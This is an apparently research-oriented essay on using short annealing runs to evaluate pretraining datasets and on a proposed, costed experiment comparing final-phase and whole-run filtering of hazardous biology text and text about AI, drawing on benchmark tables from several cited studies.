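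Meta evaluated datasets for Llama 3 in a similar way. It took a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model and lowered the learning rate linearly to zero over 40 billion tokens, with 30% of them from the dataset being tested and 70% from the default mixture. A half-trained model of this size already scores well enough on hard benchmarks for an improvement to show.

For OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues used even smaller runs, which they called microanneals. They typically mixed a candidate source of mathematics half and half with other text, then lowered the learning rate to zero while training on that small mixture. Their 19 microanneals used 130 billion tokens in total, fewer than the three final-phase runs they averaged to make the 7B model. They found, for example, that a set of mathematics problems with solutions in code became much more useful after a language model rewrote it in ordinary prose.

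Lowering the learning rate improves a model's scores whatever text it trains on, so a microanneal needs a baseline. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues compared each microanneal with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. They put the sources that beat this baseline into a candidate mixture of 100 billion tokens. They then annealed a model on the whole mixture to check that the sources worked together, and fine-tuned the result on instructions to check that it still responded well to post-training.

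### Do the rankings agree with training from scratch?

In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this directly, but compared only two datasets: FineWeb, a broad collection of web pages, and FineWeb-Edu, its educational subset. In one test, they took a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and annealed it on another 10 billion, with 30% of the text coming from the dataset under test. In the other, they trained a new model on each dataset, using 100 billion tokens. The table gives FineWeb-Edu's lead over FineWeb in percentage points.

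| Benchmark | Annealing run | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +1.51 | +2.96 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | +1.41 | +10.77 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | +0.68 | +9.39 |
| OpenBookQA | +2.60 | +3.00 |
| HellaSwag | −0.73 | −0.74 |
| PIQA | −1.57 | −1.15 |
| SIQA | −0.20 | −0.82 |
| WinoGrande | −1.11 | −0.08 |
| Average | +0.33 | +2.00 |

Annealing and training from scratch agree on which dataset is better for all eight benchmarks, though some of the differences are small enough to be noise. Annealing took about 110 GPU-hours and training from scratch took 1,200, so this is a good result for so little compute.

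The sizes of the effects agree much less well. The annealing run showed the whole difference on HellaSwag but only about a fourteenth of it on ARC-Challenge, so no single factor converts one column into the other. Some of the mismatch may come from the set-up, since the annealed model saw only about 3 billion tokens of the tested dataset and Wang and colleagues scored the two groups of models with different evaluation software.

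A short run from scratch can mislead a developer as badly as a short annealing run, because the better dataset can change as training continues. FineWeb-Edu gave a better HellaSwag score than FineWeb after 8 billion tokens, but a worse one after 380 billion.

The length of the annealing run matters too. Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025), in *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*, annealed a 7-billion-parameter model over stretches of between 2 and 75 billion tokens, with 10% of each mixture coming from the source under test. For every length they also ran a baseline on the ordinary mixture, and defined the value of a source as the difference in error:

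value = error after the baseline run − error after the run with the source.

In short runs, training on web text rephrased by a language model gave better results on medical questions than training on naturally written text chosen by a quality filter. In longer runs, the filtered text gave better results. The researchers suspect that the rephrased text was too repetitive to stay useful. A single short run would have led them to choose the wrong source, so they recommend doing several runs of increasing length and fitting a curve to the results.

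They also found that adding exam-style questions to Wikipedia articles unrelated to medicine considerably raised the model's scores on multiple-choice medical questions. It had no visible effect when the test compared the probabilities of the answers without listing them as options. This matters for filtering because a short annealing run can teach a model the format of a test and make it look as though the model had learned the subject.

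*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) suggests why early and late tests might disagree. The study resumed training from checkpoints a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through a run, each time showing the model more of the examples that a reference model had learned at a particular stage. The most useful examples were those the model was about ready to learn, and as training went on, these shifted to examples the reference model had learned later. An annealing run therefore measures how much a dataset helps a model that is already well trained, which may be more or less than it would help a model that has just started training.

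Developers seem to use short annealing runs to screen data. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on small models for personal devices, describes using them to choose examples for training a quality classifier and then to check the classifier's output. *Data Science and Technology Towards AGI Part I* (2026) combines 10-billion-token annealing runs with pretraining runs of about 120 billion tokens and with tests over a full decay phase, partly because short runs give noisier results.

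### What an annealing run leaves out

With A, F and W again standing for the test scores after no filtering, final-phase filtering and whole-run filtering, the full effect of filtering has two parts:

A − W = (A − F) + (F − W).

Annealing an ordinary checkpoint with and without the unwanted text measures A − F. It can't measure F − W, which is what the model learned about the subject in the main phase and still knows at the end, because every annealing run from that checkpoint starts with that knowledge. With the made-up scores of 50%, 45% and 30% used earlier, the annealing test would measure only 5 of the 20 points that filtering the whole run would remove.

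What the model already learned in the main phase is harmless when a developer ranks two datasets, because both annealing runs start from the same checkpoint and its influence on their scores largely cancels out. But filtering the whole run would change what the model learns in the main phase, and the developer wants to measure the effect of that change.

A late test can get the direction of an effect on a model's dispositions wrong. Tice and colleagues found that stories about misbehaving AI made the post-trained model worse when they appeared in mid-training but better when they appeared throughout the run, although the amount of text also differed.

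Minder and colleagues compared early and late comments while keeping the amount of text equal. Of 16 values, the models with early comments ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the models with late comments and the ordinary models ranked learning and creativity highest. A developer relying on an annealing test would have dropped the comments as useless for values. The same test would have led to the right conclusion about resistance to jailbreaks, where late comments worked at least as well as early ones.

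A short annealing run can answer questions about filtering that concern text added to a known checkpoint. A developer could take a checkpoint from a filtered main phase and anneal copies of it on the documents that different filters let through. If one set of documents taught the model much more of the unwanted subject than the others, that filter would be too loose. Annealing can also compare candidates for the text that replaces the removed documents, or show whether a filtered final mixture harms general ability. But testing whether filtering removes knowledge, or makes it hard to restore, requires checkpoints with different histories, because the answer depends on all of the model's training.

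### What the released checkpoints already show

Such checkpoints exist for biology. EleutherAI has released O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered and filtered models from the end of the main phase and published their scores. This table compares those scores with the ones after the final phase. "Combined" means the blocklist followed by the classifier.

| Main phase | Final phase | Robust questions, before → after | Cloze test, before → after |
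|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Unfiltered | 38.25% → 42.97% | 36.06% → 36.34% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 33.29% → 35.37% | 25.65% → 24.44% |
| Blocklist | Combined | 33.29% → 33.99% | 25.65% → 26.77% |
| Combined | Combined | 33.53% → 35.25% | 24.72% → 25.74% |
| Combined | Blocklist | 33.53% → 36.75% | 24.72% → 25.19% |

The unfiltered model had almost reached its full score on the cloze test before the final phase began. Another 50 billion tokens, rich in scientific papers, added only 0.3 points. Filtering only the final phase could therefore have prevented almost no learning on this test. If it lowered the score, it would have to do so by letting the model forget what it had already learned.

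The unfiltered model's multiple-choice score rose by 4.7 points in the final phase, but a late filter would probably not have prevented all of that rise. The filtered models also gained between 0.7 and 3.2 points during filtered final phases, probably because they practised answering questions and because the learning rate fell. Subtracting those gains from 4.7 leaves 1.5 to 4 points that the late biology text may have taught the unfiltered model, compared with 7.6 points for using the blocklist throughout. These are differences between single runs, so they could easily be off by a point or two.

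Comparing a model from before the final phase with one from after it doesn't isolate the effect of a filter. During the final phase, all five models lost between 7 and 16 points on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word. The unfiltered model lost the most, so filtering can't be the main cause of the drop.

### How to run the missing comparison

A team could start from two of these checkpoints, the unfiltered one and the one filtered with the blocklist, and train each on both an unfiltered and a filtered final mixture. That fills all four cells of the design:

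| Starting checkpoint | Unfiltered final phase | Filtered final phase |
|---|---|---|
| **Unfiltered main phase** | A: no filtering | F: final-phase filtering |
| **Filtered main phase** | M: main-phase filtering only | W: whole-run filtering |

A and W already exist as single runs, but the team should train them again. EleutherAI says it is still uploading its models' optimizer states. If the states for these checkpoints are missing, the team will have to restart the optimizer for every new run, which EleutherAI may not have done for the published models. All four cells should use the same number of tokens and the original learning-rate schedule.

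Many of the documents that the blocklist removes from the final mixture are research papers or practice questions. If ordinary web pages replaced them, the filtered model would get less science and less question practice as well as less hazardous biology. A fairer rule is to replace each document with one of the same kind, so that a paper is replaced by a paper on another subject and a multiple-choice question by another multiple-choice question.

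To train their filtered model, Minder and colleagues masked the loss on harmful documents instead of replacing them. This keeps the rest of the data in the same order, but leaves the harmful documents in as context.

A narrower filter would make replacement easier. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with a much less strict classifier threshold, which removed only 0.94% of main-phase documents and 2.02% of final-phase documents. This model's cloze score was 7.0 points below the unfiltered model's, while the blocklist model's was 11.9 points below. The blocklist is still the better choice for a first experiment because its effect is larger, so a small part of that effect would be easier to detect.

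Each cell needs several runs with the documents in a different random order. Suppose that scores vary between such runs with a standard deviation of one point, which is a guess. The difference between two cells with n runs each then has a standard error of

√(2/n) points,

or about 0.8 with three runs. A late filter that lowered the score by 2.4 points would stand out clearly, while a drop of 1.5 points would be doubtful. The team could begin with three runs per cell and add more to A and F if the result were close. Extra runs of the final phase can't show how much the main phases themselves vary, since there is only one of each kind. Repeating W from the checkpoint filtered with the combined method would be a partial check.

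The knowledge tests should include the cloze questions and the loss on unseen biology papers, with ordinary school and college biology as a control. The most informative comparison may be between M − W, which is how much a model that knows little of the subject learns from the late text, and A − F, which is how much a model that already knows the subject loses when that text is withheld. Diminishing returns should make M − W larger, whereas the two would be equal if late text added a fixed amount of knowledge. If M − W is larger, estimating the benefit of a late filter from the damage done by an unfiltered final phase would give too high a figure.

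Filtering biology text would show little about how filtering affects dispositions, so testing those requires a separate filter on text about AI. Tice and colleagues' unfiltered model began from the same O'Brien checkpoint, so the runs in cell A can serve both experiments if they share a final mixture. The AI experiment would need three more cells: the unfiltered checkpoint with AI text filtered late, and Tice and colleagues' filtered main phase with each ending, filtered and unfiltered. The team should give these models the same post-training and ask them the 4,174 scenario questions before and after it, since their ranking may change.

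Finally, the team would retrain each biology model on papers about the missing subject and, separately, on unrelated text, to see whether the late filter had only hidden the knowledge. A quick recovery would show up in the first few hundred steps, so the team should test the models often at the start.

### What the experiment would cost

One of Tice and colleagues' full runs takes 20,000 GPU-hours, which cost about $35,000 at $1.75 an hour. A final phase of 50 billion tokens is one eleventh of the run's 550 billion, so it should take about 1,800 GPU-hours and cost $3,200. This estimate may be too high, because O'Brien and colleagues calculate only about 15,600 GPU-hours for a base model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, which gives roughly 1,400 for a final phase.

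| Part of the experiment | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: four cells, three runs each | 21,800 | $38,200 |
| Two retraining tests on each of those 12 models | 800 | $1,400 |
| AI text: three further cells, three runs each | 16,400 | $28,600 |
| Total | 39,000 | $68,200 |

The retraining figure uses the same hourly price and assumes that each test takes 17 hours on two GPUs, as O'Brien and colleagues report. The table leaves out post-training, staff time, failed runs and preparing the mixtures. The biology part costs only slightly more than a single full run, whereas training its 12 models from scratch would cost about $420,000. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000.

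### Where late filtering saves money

Sorting the text is a small part of the cost of filtering a whole run. O'Brien and colleagues estimate the arithmetic operations in training from the number of parameters P and the number of tokens D:

operations = 8.32 × P × D.

Training compute is usually estimated as 6 operations per parameter per token. The paper's factor is higher, mainly because recomputing intermediate results to save memory adds operations. For 6.86 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, the paper's formula gives 3.14 × 10²² operations.

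| Task | Operations | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and training the classifier | 1.84 × 10²⁰ | 0.58% |
| Classifying main-phase text | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 0.22% |
| Classifying final-phase text | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |

Preparing the classifier took more than twice as many operations as running it on both phases, mostly because a 70-billion-parameter model generated and labelled its training examples. A developer who filters only the final phase still has to prepare the classifier, so they save only the 0.22% for classifying the main-phase text. That share would be even smaller for a larger model trained on the same text, since training takes more operations as the model grows and classification doesn't.

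Counting operations does understate how much GPU time filtering takes. The whole filtering job occupied 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or 2,900 GPU-hours. That is 18% of the GPU time that O'Brien and colleagues calculate for training a model. Presumably the GPUs were far from fully used, and some of the time went to steps that don't need them. At $1.75 per GPU-hour, the job would cost about $5,000, still well below the cost of a training run. A team can also reuse the filtered text for every model it trains.

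The large saving comes when a developer changes the filter and repeats only the final phase, for $3,200, instead of a full run of this size, for $35,000. The difference is the cost of the main phase, but repeating that phase is the only way to get a model that never trained on the text the filter removes.
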